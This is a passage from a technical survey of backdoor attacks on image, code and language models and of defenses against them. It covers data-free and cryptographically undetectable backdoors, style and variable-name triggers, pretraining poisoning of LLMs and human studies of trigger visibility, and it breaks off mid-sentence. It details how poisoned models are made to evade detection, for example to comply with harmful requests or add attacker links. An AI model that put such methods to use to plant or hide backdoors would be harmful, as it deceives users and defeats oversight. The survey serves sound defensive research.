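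To evade Neural Cleanse, Hong and colleagues mostly changed the trigger. On 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, a patch of more than 12 × 12 pixels reduced the detection rate to 10% with an ASR above 98%. An 8 × 8 patch reduced the detection rate to zero, but with an ASR of 93%. An attacker who poisons data could make the same trade-offs, and a patch covering nearly a fifth of the image is easy to notice.

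### A backdoor made without data

In DFBA, the attacker doesn't need even a handful of images. Cao, Jia and colleagues, in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, pick one neuron in each layer before the output and turn them into a path that only the trigger can activate. The first neuron ignores every pixel outside the trigger's position. Its output is

$$s_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{n \in \Gamma} w_n (x_n - \delta_n) + \lambda\Big)$$

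where $\Gamma$ is the set of pixels under the trigger, $\delta_n$ is the trigger's value at pixel $n$, $w_n$ is the neuron's weight for that pixel, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. The attacker sets $\delta_n$ to the highest legal value where the weight is positive and to the lowest elsewhere. Any other pixel value then lowers the sum, and the neuron stays silent if

$$\sum_{n \in \Gamma} |w_n (x_n - \delta_n)| \ge \lambda$$

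For example, the trigger could be four pixels with values 1, 0, 1 and 0, with weights of size 1 and $\lambda = 0.2$. A clean image with values 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 at those pixels deviates from the trigger by 0.6 in total, so the neuron outputs 0. The trigger itself makes the neuron output 0.2. If each of three later neurons on the path multiplies its input by 10, the signal reaches 200, and the output weights add it to the target class's score and subtract it from the others.

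Across ten combinations of network and dataset, only one clean test image activated the path, while every triggered image did. The ASR was 100% in all ten. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on every dataset except ImageNet, where it fell by about 2.6 points. Cao and colleagues also checked that the small patch wasn't simply a powerful adversarial pattern. On handwritten digits, a 2 × 2 trigger always worked on the backdoored network, while a pattern optimized under the same limits succeeded only 9.8% of the time without the backdoor.

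The claim that DFBA is "provably undetectable" depends on the backdoor path staying inactive on every input the defender uses. The path's neurons then all output zero, and on those inputs the network behaves exactly like a copy without those neurons, which has no backdoor. So a defense that relies only on the outputs for such inputs, or on the gradients of the outputs with respect to them, must produce the same result for both networks. Cao and colleagues prove in the same way that fine-tuning on such inputs leaves the path unchanged.

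The condition has to hold for every input the defense uses, including the ones it creates. Neural Cleanse changes images step by step, and the proof covers it only if none of its trial patches activates the path. Following gradients is unlikely to lead the search to a patch that does, because an inactive neuron provides no gradient toward the trigger. The table compares the proof with the experiments.

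| Defense | Does the proof apply? | Result against DFBA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes, if no trial patch activates the path | Caught none of five models on digits or on CIFAR-10 |
| MNTD | Yes, if no query activates the path | Caught none of five models on digits or on CIFAR-10 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, if no training image activates the path | ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| I-BAU | Only if none of its reconstructed triggers activates the path | ASR of 100% on digits; 10% on CIFAR-10, with accuracy down from 80.2% to 18.6% |
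| Fine-pruning | No | ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| Lipschitz pruning | No | ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| PatchCleanser, which covers parts of each incoming image and compares the predictions | No | Stopped a small trigger, but not a large one or two small copies |

The attacker has to adapt the attack to survive pruning. Fine-pruning removes paths that are silent on clean images, so in the adapted version clean images also activate the backdoor path, but less strongly than triggered ones. The proof requires a silent path, so it no longer applies. To survive Lipschitz pruning, the attacker keeps the weights in the middle layers moderate and puts the large ones in the output layer, which that defense doesn't prune.

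The proof also doesn't cover a defender who reads the weights. In its basic form, DFBA leaves neurons with conspicuously many weights of exactly zero. Cao and colleagues suggest that a defender could count the zeros or remove first-layer neurons that never respond to clean images. They get past both defenses by replacing the zeros with small random values, which lowers performance by less than one point. They acknowledge that this weakens the theoretical guarantee, and the modified version has no proof.

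### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use a much stricter definition. They start from an honest training procedure that returns a classifier $h$. The attacker's procedure returns another classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly and flip the classifier's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ gives nearly the same verdicts on both kinds of classifier:

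$$\big|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, the size of the problem. The right-hand side eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. So the definition covers all efficient tests, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas DFBA's proof covers a few kinds of test on inputs that happen to miss the trigger.

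The meaning depends on what the tester can examine. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box tester also has the network's architecture and all its weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor in any classifier from black-box tests by using digital signatures, which let people verify who wrote a message. The attacker treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and adds a circuit that overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret signing key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even after seeing other triggered inputs. The method assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, and most of cryptography already assumes this. But the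 method doesn't disguise the added circuit, so someone who examines the network may well notice it.

The white-box result is harder to achieve and covers much simpler models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random from a normal distribution, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the same algorithm on the same data but draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution, which contains a secret direction. A cosine changes sign when its argument moves by half a period, so the attacker wants a short vector $k$ for which every $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to any input then flips the sign of every term. For example, a sum of 0.7 becomes about −0.7,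 and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

To find the backdoor, a defender would have to tell the attacker's vectors from ordinary random ones. This is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, and solving it efficiently would also solve problems about short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A second construction, for a one-layer ReLU network, relies instead on the assumption that finding a sparse hidden pattern in noisy data is hard. Unlike the signature, the cosine backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

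None of this shows that the practical attacks are undetectable. The white-box theorem concerns networks whose first layer stays random, but every layer of the image classifiers in the experiments above was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training of the random layer. They also say that backdoors made by poisoning data probably don't meet their definition of undetectability, given the success of Spectral Signatures. They think some handcrafted backdoors might, but nobody has proved it.

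DFBA illustrates the difference, because its trigger isn't protected by any hard mathematical problem. Every pixel of the trigger has either the highest or the lowest allowed value, so a 4 × 4 greyscale patch has only $2^{16}$ = 65,536 possible patterns. The patch fits in 625 positions on an image of a handwritten digit, which gives about 41 million combinations. A defender who suspected DFBA and knew the patch size could try them all on a small digit classifier. Colour makes the count far larger, but a defender with access to the weights can use them instead of trying every combination.

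The theorem implies that, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can certify every network as free of backdoors or as robust to small changes to the input. Even if a user specifies the exact algorithm and data, a contractor who chooses the random numbers can still insert a backdoor.

### How defenders can respond

A defender can weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the outputs. Inputs that lie close together then get nearly the same output, so a trigger that makes only a small change loses its effect. The defender must guess the size of that change, because more noise protects against larger triggers but reduces accuracy. An attacker who knows the noise level can also prepare a larger trigger. Further training is less reliable. An attacker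 can build the signature backdoor so that gradient descent never changes it, and both kinds of weight editing were designed to survive fine-tuning.

Iwahana and colleagues try to work out what the trigger does inside the network without ever seeing it. They use a quantity called the trigger-activated change, or TAC, which is the average difference that the trigger makes to a neuron's activation:

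$$\mathrm{TAC}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[a_i(x+\delta) - a_i(x)\big]$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $\delta$ is the trigger. Neurons with a high TAC are the ones to repair, but a defender without triggered images can't calculate it. As a substitute, the defender takes the features $\hat{x}_i$ of some clean images in the last hidden layer and looks for the smallest single shift $s_k$ that would move all of them into class $k$:

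$$s_k^* = \arg\min_{s} \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(s + \hat{x}_i) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

Here $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the output weights of the two classes. The condition leaves out the output layer's bias terms, although the network has them. Unlike Neural Cleanse, which searches for a patch of pixels through the whole network, this search involves only the last layer. It is therefore a convex problem that standard software can solve exactly.

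With two classes, if $w_k - w_j = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the worst clean image falls short of class $k$ by 10, the smallest shift has length 10/5 = 2. If another class needs a shift of only 0.5, it is the more likely target. The defender calculates the shift for every class and flags any class whose shift is abnormally short, because the backdoor has probably brought that class's boundary closer to the other images. They then fine-tune the network so that clean images keep their true labels even after the shift.

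On a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, the calculated shift correlated closely with the true TAC. Iwahana and colleagues report that their method suppressed backdoors better than earlier methods on three datasets while keeping clean accuracy high.

Judging by the two sets of formulas, the method should also suit DFBA. It changes the features directly, so the path's inactivity on clean images doesn't protect the backdoor. The last neuron on the path has a large positive weight to the target class and large negative weights to the rest. If those weights are 10 and −10, a shift of 1 along that neuron closes a gap of 20. For an ordinary class with a weight difference of length 2, closing the same gap takes a shift of 10.

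The discriminator attack looks like a harder case. An attacker who controls training can make the network amplify a tiny change in the input as much as they like. A trigger small enough to escape notice can therefore cause a large change in the features, contrary to what Iwahana and colleagues argue. If the features of triggered dog images land among those of real birds, the shift from dog to bird may be no shorter than in a clean network, and the target class need not stand out. An all-to-all attack could also evade the method, as it evades Neural Cleanse.

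Hong and colleagues doubt that any defense can find arbitrary backdoors in a finished network, and compare the task to finding every malicious function in a compiled program. They believe that for any one backdoored network, some defense would expose it, but the difficulty is knowing which one to use. They would rather have the contractor supply a cryptographic proof that the contractor trained the model as agreed. Such proofs exist in principle but still require too much computation for large networks. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the proof must cover the random numbers used in training, which the user could supply or several independent servers could generate together. Even then, the proof suits a user who knows exactly how the model should be trained and is only renting the hardware, not one who is also paying for the contractor's expertise.

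## Attacks on text and code models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can only add, remove or replace whole tokens, and a reader can see each of those changes, whereas nobody would notice a pixel changed by two brightness levels. To escape notice, the altered text has to look like something a person would have written.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes how text triggers progressed from inserted words and phrases to sentences rewritten in a particular style or grammatical structure. Code triggers are more constrained, because the program still has to run and do the same job. The simplest are pieces of dead code behind a condition that is never true, such as `sin(0.7) < -1`. Renaming variables is less obvious and also doesn't affect what the program does.

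Trigger reverse-engineering is also harder on text. Neural Cleanse uses gradients to adjust a patch in small steps, but one word can't be gradually changed into another. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) adds that some words legitimately influence a classifier. A defender looking for a trigger that makes a model label text as positive may find "magnificent", which isn't a backdoor trigger.

### Filters that look for improbable words

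An inserted trigger word is usually out of place, and a defender can measure this with a language model. The perplexity of a text with tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

and it is high when the model gives the tokens low probabilities. If each of five words has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Adding a meaningless "cf" with a probability of 0.00001 raises it to about 46.

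ONION, a filter from 2021, removes each word in turn and flags those whose removal lowers the input's perplexity by more than a threshold set on clean text. KillBadCode applies the same idea to code. It uses an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the few before it, and looks for tokens whose removal makes the code more natural.

*LoRAScan* (2026) tested ONION on 12,475 prompts with triggers from several published attacks on language models. ONION rejected 72.1% of them and let through 94.4% of the clean prompts. The paper's own detector rejected 98.5% of the triggered prompts. But it monitors the activations in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that people train instead of the whole model, so it only applies to backdoors in such adapters.

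### Renaming variables when the victim's data differ

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents STAB, an attack that uses variable names as the trigger. The attacker publishes altered programs in public repositories and waits for a victim to collect some of them. Since the victim also collects code from elsewhere, the attacker has to choose the names using a surrogate model trained on different data.

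The attacker trains this surrogate with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights $\theta$ where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta)$$

In each step, the attacker moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Training this way favours flat regions of the loss. For example, with a single weight $w$, the losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$ are both lowest at $w = 0$, but moving the weight 0.1 away from there raises the flatter loss, $w^2$, by 0.01 and raises $100w^2$ by 1.

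A network trained on different data ends up with different weights. Chang and colleagues argue that a surrogate in a sharp minimum relies on quirks of its own dataset, so a trigger that exploits those quirks fails on models trained on other data, while a surrogate in a flat region relies on patterns common to most code. This is plausible, but treating the victims as if their weights were near the surrogate's is only an analogy. The surrogate is a small transformer with a different architecture from the victims, so its weights don't correspond to theirs.

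The attacker chooses the names by giving each variable a probability distribution over possible names. These distributions can change gradually, so the attacker can use gradients to adjust them all together. Extra loss terms keep a variable's new name the same wherever the variable appears and different from the other variables' names. STAB's older competitor, AFRAIDOOR, picks the names one variable at a time.

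Chang and colleagues used three collections of Python code and two tasks, predicting a function's name and describing what the function does. The attacker wanted "load_data" as the predicted name, or a fixed sentence as the description. The table gives the ASR of STAB for the first task, with AFRAIDOOR's in brackets, when the victim is a code model called CodeT5-small. (The paper's caption swaps surrogate and victim, but its averages only make sense in the arrangement shown here.)

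| Surrogate's data | Victim trained on Py150 | Victim trained on CodeSearchNet | Victim trained on PyTorrent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Py150 | 77.5% (77.1%) | 94.7% (85.7%) | 79.6% (75.9%) |
| CodeSearchNet | 76.8% (67.0%) | 95.6% (94.3%) | 80.9% (78.7%) |
| PyTorrent | 76.5% (63.5%) | 95.1% (90.4%) | 81.1% (80.7%) |

The two attacks perform almost equally when the surrogate and the victim share a dataset, but when the datasets differ, AFRAIDOOR loses up to 14 points and STAB at most 1.5. Chang and colleagues put STAB's advantage across datasets at 12.4%. Averaging their figures over every pairing of different datasets, both tasks and both victim models gives 85.0% for STAB and 77.5% for AFRAIDOOR, a smaller gap of 7.5 points.

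An ablation on the other victim model, PLBART, partly supports the explanation. Training the surrogate in the ordinary way lowered the ASR by 1.6 to 5.5 points, or about two-thirds of STAB's lead over AFRAIDOOR on PLBART. The rest of the lead presumably comes from the better search for names.

### What the filters found in the code

The next table shows each defense's recall, the share of poisoned programs it found. The ranges cover all three victim datasets and both tasks, with CodeT5 as the victim model.

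| Defense | Fixed dead code | AFRAIDOOR | STAB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral Signatures, adapted to code | 16–39% | 2–11% | 1–5% |
| ONION | 19–46% | 4–16% | 2–7% |
| KillBadCode | 99.99–100% | 23–29% | 18–24% |

KillBadCode found every program poisoned with fixed dead code in all tests but one, where it missed 0.01% of them. The ASR after filtering was zero. It did equally well against dead code that varies according to a grammar. But it also flagged a lot of clean code. The F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, imply that only 21% to 29% of the programs flagged in the fixed-trigger tests were poisoned. With 5% of the data poisoned, the defender would discard roughly a fifth of the training set.

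The same calculation makes the STAB results look worse for the defender. Only 4% to 9% of the programs KillBadCode flagged were poisoned, so it did little better than picking programs at random. Spectral Signatures and ONION did worse than random, since each flagged about a tenth of the data and found at most 7% of the poisoned programs. Chang and colleagues report an average ASR of 73.2% after filtering with KillBadCode when the datasets differed.

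None of these defenses checks the outputs, where the attack is easy to see. In the smallest dataset, 5% of the training data is 2,500 functions, all named "load_data". A defender who counted how often each name occurs would probably notice. Chang and colleagues report no ASR for a model trained without poison, so some of the chosen names may mislead a clean model too. Both victim models are small by current standards, and the poison enters only during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower dataset.

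### Writing style as a trigger

An attack on a model that writes text can succeed without replacing the whole answer. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes BadStyle, an attack in which the model answers normally but adds a line that sends the reader to a website. The trigger is the prompt's style, such as that of the Bible or a legal document. The attacker uses a language model to rewrite ordinary prompts in that style without changing their meaning.

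Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful when the response to a triggered prompt contains the attacker's text. They also report the share of clean prompts that produce the same text, which they call the false positive rate. They check that the model still answers well by comparing its responses with reference answers using METEOR, which is scored from 0 to 1.

The false positive rate matters as much as the ASR. In one test, the trigger was a prompt reworded by ChatGPT, and a DeepSeek model had an ASR of 98.5% and a false positive rate of 97.5%. The model was adding the text to nearly every answer, with or without the trigger, which a user would soon notice.

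In BadStyle, the attacker publishes a model that a company uses to process incoming messages, such as support tickets. The attacker sends the company a ticket written in the chosen style, and the model puts the attacker's text into a summary or a draft reply. In one of the attack's two versions, the attacker hides instructions in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before every conversation. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. This version's ASR with the Bible style was 90.0% on GPT-4 but only 31.5% on the smaller Phi-4.

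In the other version, the attacker fine-tunes the model on poisoned data. Ordinary fine-tuning often installed the backdoor poorly because the loss averages over all tokens of a response. If 10 of 200 tokens are the attacker's text, they contribute a twentieth of the loss. Wei and colleagues add one loss term for the attacker's text alone and another that penalizes the model for producing that text after clean prompts. These terms raised the ASR for the Bible style on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 from 50.5% to 96.0%. The fine-tuned models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a fifth of the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

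The attacker doesn't need to know how the company will use the model. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on general instructions and tested it on support tickets. The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1, which was also used to calculate the perplexities for ONION.

| Trigger | ASR | False positive rate | Triggered tickets flagged by ONION |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word "cf" | 100.0% | 1.0% | 78.5% |
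| A fixed, irrelevant sentence | 99.5% | 36.5% | 8.5% |
| Bible style | 100.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Informal style | 90.5% | 9.5% | 1.5% |
| Legal style | 90.0% | 73.5% | 0.5% |

ONION flagged 2.0% of clean tickets and no larger a share of tickets in the three styles. It removes one word at a time, and a style doesn't depend on any one word. Plain perplexity filtering also failed. On the general instructions, clean prompts had an average perplexity of 19.1, while prompts rewritten as numbered steps had 10.8, so the triggered text scored as more natural than the clean text.

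Wei and colleagues call these triggers imperceptible, but they measured naturalness with language models and didn't ask human readers. An employee may well find the word "betwixt" odd in a support ticket. The legal style would attract less attention, but many people write to companies in a similar style, which probably explains its false positive rate of 73.5%.

### BAIT and the search for the target text

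For a defender who has only the finished model, recovering the trigger is harder with a language model than with an image classifier, because the target can be any text. Neural Cleanse can try each class of a ten-class image classifier as the target, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible targets of seven tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that search for the trigger and the target together fail to converge.

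BAIT searches only for the target text, which the model learns as a fixed sequence during poisoning. Each token of the target therefore makes the next one very likely, even without the trigger. The defender takes a few clean prompts (20 by default), adds the same token to the end of each, and lets the model continue. For most tokens, the continuations differ from prompt to prompt, but after the first token of the target, the model tends to continue with the rest of the target every time. The defender repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if some sequence has a high average probability across the prompts. The method needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

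Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.98, while five adapted older methods averaged 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a method scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Shen and colleagues mainly studied fine-tuning attacks in which the target text is always the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also observed that backdoored models produce the target text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

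A stealthy trigger does not protect a backdoor from defenses that search for the attacker's target text. One such defense, BAIT, recovered that text in 329 of 360 models (91.4%) that Wei and colleagues had backdoored with word, sentence or style triggers. They also found that an attacker who prepares for BAIT can cut its recovery rate to 31.9% with little loss in attack success rate. BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input.

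### Getting a model to reveal its poison

Language models memorize parts of their training data, which a defender can use to find a backdoor's trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) give a model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collect its output under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The defender then tests the most frequently recurring pieces of text as possible triggers.

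A defender can recognize a real trigger by three measurable signs. The other tokens in the prompt give it little attention (the weight a transformer gives to one token when processing another), the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model produces without the trigger. The defender doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

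According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. AI News reports that the scanner outperformed BAIT but is limited by its focus on fixed triggers.

Triggers based on meaning look harder to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a prompt showing an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, and only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. That experiment tested only the scanner's memorization step. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when the defender already knows the malicious behavior. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

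### How many poisoned documents a large model needs

Most of these attacks poison the fine-tuning data or come from whoever publishes the model. An outsider can more easily reach pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses text from the public web. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

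In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models need more poisoned documents. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it didn't work. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

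They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the ASR. Results for GPT-3.5-turbo were similar. A poisoning rate is therefore of little use for language models unless the size of the dataset is also given.

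The pretraining result is about how much poison an attack needs, not how well it can be hidden. The poisoned documents contained hundreds of random tokens, which a perplexity filter should find easily. Writing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more poisoned documents.

It is also uncertain whether such a backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues state that they didn't test this, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites them as evidence that the backdoor survives. They did find that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switches the model's language. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier work in which poison survived later training when it made up 0.01% to 0.1% of the pretraining data, a far larger share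 than 250 documents would be for a large model.

Backdoors from fine-tuning don't always last either. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests gave an ASR above 90%. When only 0.5% were poisoned, later training on clean human preferences deactivated the backdoor in models of three sizes. The study's models had at most 8 billion parameters.

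## Measuring how well an attack hides

Papers describe nearly all the attacks in the preceding sections as stealthy. This can mean that people can't see the trigger, that poisoned images don't form a cluster, or only that one defense failed. A failed defense is weak evidence of stealth, because another defense may rely on a different signal. Researchers can test stealth more directly by showing the images to people, or by calculating how much the backdoor changes the image, its features and the network's weights.

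### What people notice

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) recreated ten backdoor attacks, including BadNets, the hidden-trigger attack and WaNet, on six image datasets. It also included ten evasion attacks, which alter an input to fool a network that has no backdoor. Computer science students at three institutions filled in 1,526 questionnaires of 20 items each, giving about 30,000 judgments.

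Each questionnaire used one of three settings. Some viewers saw the original image beside the altered one and said whether the two looked identical. Others saw three clean images from the same dataset and then judged whether each suspect image was benign. The rest judged suspect images without any images for comparison. Some images were unaltered, so the study also measured false alarms.

| What the viewer could compare with | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | Difference |
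| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original image | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| Three clean images from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

Liu and colleagues expected viewers without reference images to do worst. Because the detection rate instead rose from 62.2% to 67.9%, they reject the idea that novices easily miss altered images. But viewers without references also flagged more of the clean images, an increase of 11.2 points compared with 5.7 for the altered ones. This suggests that they were more suspicious of every image and slightly worse at telling altered images from clean ones.

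The averages combine triggers with very different detection rates. Viewers flagged small patches about 90% of the time in every setting. They flagged the faint noise that some backdoor attacks spread over the whole image 70% to 80% of the time. WaNet's warp was the hardest backdoor trigger to see. Viewers flagged it 28.5% of the time beside the original, 17.8% with reference images and 32.6% with nothing to compare it with. The rate with reference images was only about five points above the rate for clean images. Viewers noticed an Instagram colour filter 98.6% of the time beside the original but only 33% to 39% of the time without it, since a filtered photograph still looks ordinary.

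At these rates, a manual review might achieve little. Suppose a reviewer checks 50,000 training images, 250 of which carry a trigger as hard to see as WaNet's. The students took a median of 66 seconds to check 20 images when they had references, so the review would take about 46 hours. The reviewer would flag about 45 triggered images and 6,200 clean ones. Triggered images would make up 0.7% of the flagged images, compared with 0.5% of the whole set. If the trigger were a patch, the reviewer would find about 220 of the 250 and would probably notice that they all had the same patch.

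How well people spot an attack also depends on the images. Viewers flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photographs in every setting, but viewers without references flagged 48.8% of clean images from MNIST-M, which puts handwritten digits over scraps of photographs. Small patches were harder to see on large photographs, and noise was harder to see in a busy picture than on a plain background.

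(Liu and colleagues first tried to recruit paid workers online. In 200 questionnaires, those workers called identical pairs and completely different pairs "different" about equally often, so the researchers abandoned the attempt.)

### Viewers who know the trick

In their own test of WaNet, Nguyen and Tran explained to 40 people how the attack works, then showed them 25 traffic signs and a warped copy of each, mixed together, and asked which images were genuine. The viewers misjudged 38.6% of the warped images and 17.4% of the clean ones, or 28.0% overall.

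The viewers therefore caught 61.4% of the warped images, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that people can't detect the trigger. The students in *Hide and Seek* caught at most a third. Much of the gap is probably because the viewers knew what to look for. They noticed, for instance, when a round sign wasn't perfectly round or a sign's edge was slightly curved. They could also compare each warped sign with its original elsewhere in the set. When the trigger was a patch, they caught 91.3%, close to the rate in *Hide and Seek*.

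Doan and colleagues used the same design for LIRA, also with 40 viewers. The error rates were 60.8% for triggered images and 40.0% for clean ones. This means the viewers called 39.2% of the triggered images and 40.0% of the clean images fake, so they couldn't tell the two apart. But LIRA's changes are so small that some of the pairs may have been almost identical on the screen.

The LIRA paper reports the same figures for WaNet and the older attacks as the WaNet paper, so Doan and colleagues presumably copied them. If so, different groups of people judged LIRA and WaNet, and they may have had different instructions. Each test also used only 25 original images. The 1,000 answers about triggered images are 40 opinions on each of 25 images, which is much less evidence than 1,000 separate images would give.

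### Training images and test inputs

A reviewer of training data can take time, see many poisoned images together and compare each image with its label. If the data come from a public dataset, the reviewer may also have the originals. Someone watching the inputs to a working model usually sees each image alone and has no original to compare it with.

The attacker may also alter the training images and the test images differently. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the changes to both on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For Narcissus, the largest change to any value was 0.063 in the training images and 0.188 in the test images. For Adap-Patch, which trains the network on faint patches and uses opaque ones at test time, the figures were 0.315 and 0.913. A viewing test on only one set of images does not show whether people would notice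 the changes in the other.

In the hidden-trigger attack, the training images contain only faint noise, while the test image has a visible patch. Liu and colleagues assessed this attack on its training images, so its score doesn't reflect how visible the patch is. Their viewers judged only the images, so the scores for BadNets and similar attacks don't account for the wrong labels, which would help a reviewer of the training set spot the poisoned examples.

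Liu and colleagues conclude that people can easily detect clean-label poison, with or without references, which would remove much of the reason for using clean labels. But they tested only two clean-label attacks, the hidden-trigger attack and one that adds a gradual ramp of brightness to the image.

### Whether a calculation can replace a viewer

Viewing studies are slow, so most attack papers report a numerical measure of how much the trigger changes the image. Liu and colleagues calculated 24 such measures and checked whether they ranked the attacks in the same order as the viewers did. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

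$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attacks and $d_i$ is the difference between attack $i$'s two ranks. $\rho$ is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of four attacks differ only in swapping the last two, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

The table shows how five of the measures correlate with the viewers' detection rates. LPIPS compares the features that a pretrained network computes for the two images. SAM treats colours as vectors and measures the angle between the original and altered colours.

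| Measure of change | Beside the original | With reference images | With nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total change to all pixels | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Largest change to one pixel | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

With 23 versions of the attacks in the comparison, a correlation below about 0.4 could easily be due to chance. The better measures predict what people notice when they can see the original, as expected, since the measures also compare each image with its original. They are much worse at predicting whether an image looks suspicious by itself. The colour filter is an extreme case, because it changes the image hugely in numerical terms but the result looks natural.

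The measures agree better with viewers within a single family of attacks. For attacks that spread noise over the whole image, several measures had correlations of about 0.8 with viewers' judgments, even without the original image for comparison. The largest change to any one pixel, which many attackers limit, had almost no correlation (0.05 with reference images). An evasion attack by Carlini and Wagner had a slightly larger maximum pixel change than several others but altered the image far less in total. Only 23.3% of viewers noticed it beside the original, the lowest rate of any attack in that setting.

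### Footprints in pixels, features and weights

Tajalli and colleagues extend the measurements to the inside of the network. They argue that nobody can observe stealth itself, because no finite set of tests covers every way of looking for a backdoor. People can instead measure a footprint, which is a difference that the backdoor makes to the image, the features or the weights.

The evaluation covers ten attacks on four datasets, all trained with a ResNet18 and usually at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3% of the whole training set. DFBA poisons no data, so it has only one version for each dataset, which brings the total to 76 configurations. Earlier sections cover all of these attacks except DFST, in which the attacker controls training and uses a style filter as the trigger.

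For the image, the simplest measures add up the changes or take the largest one. If $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$, then

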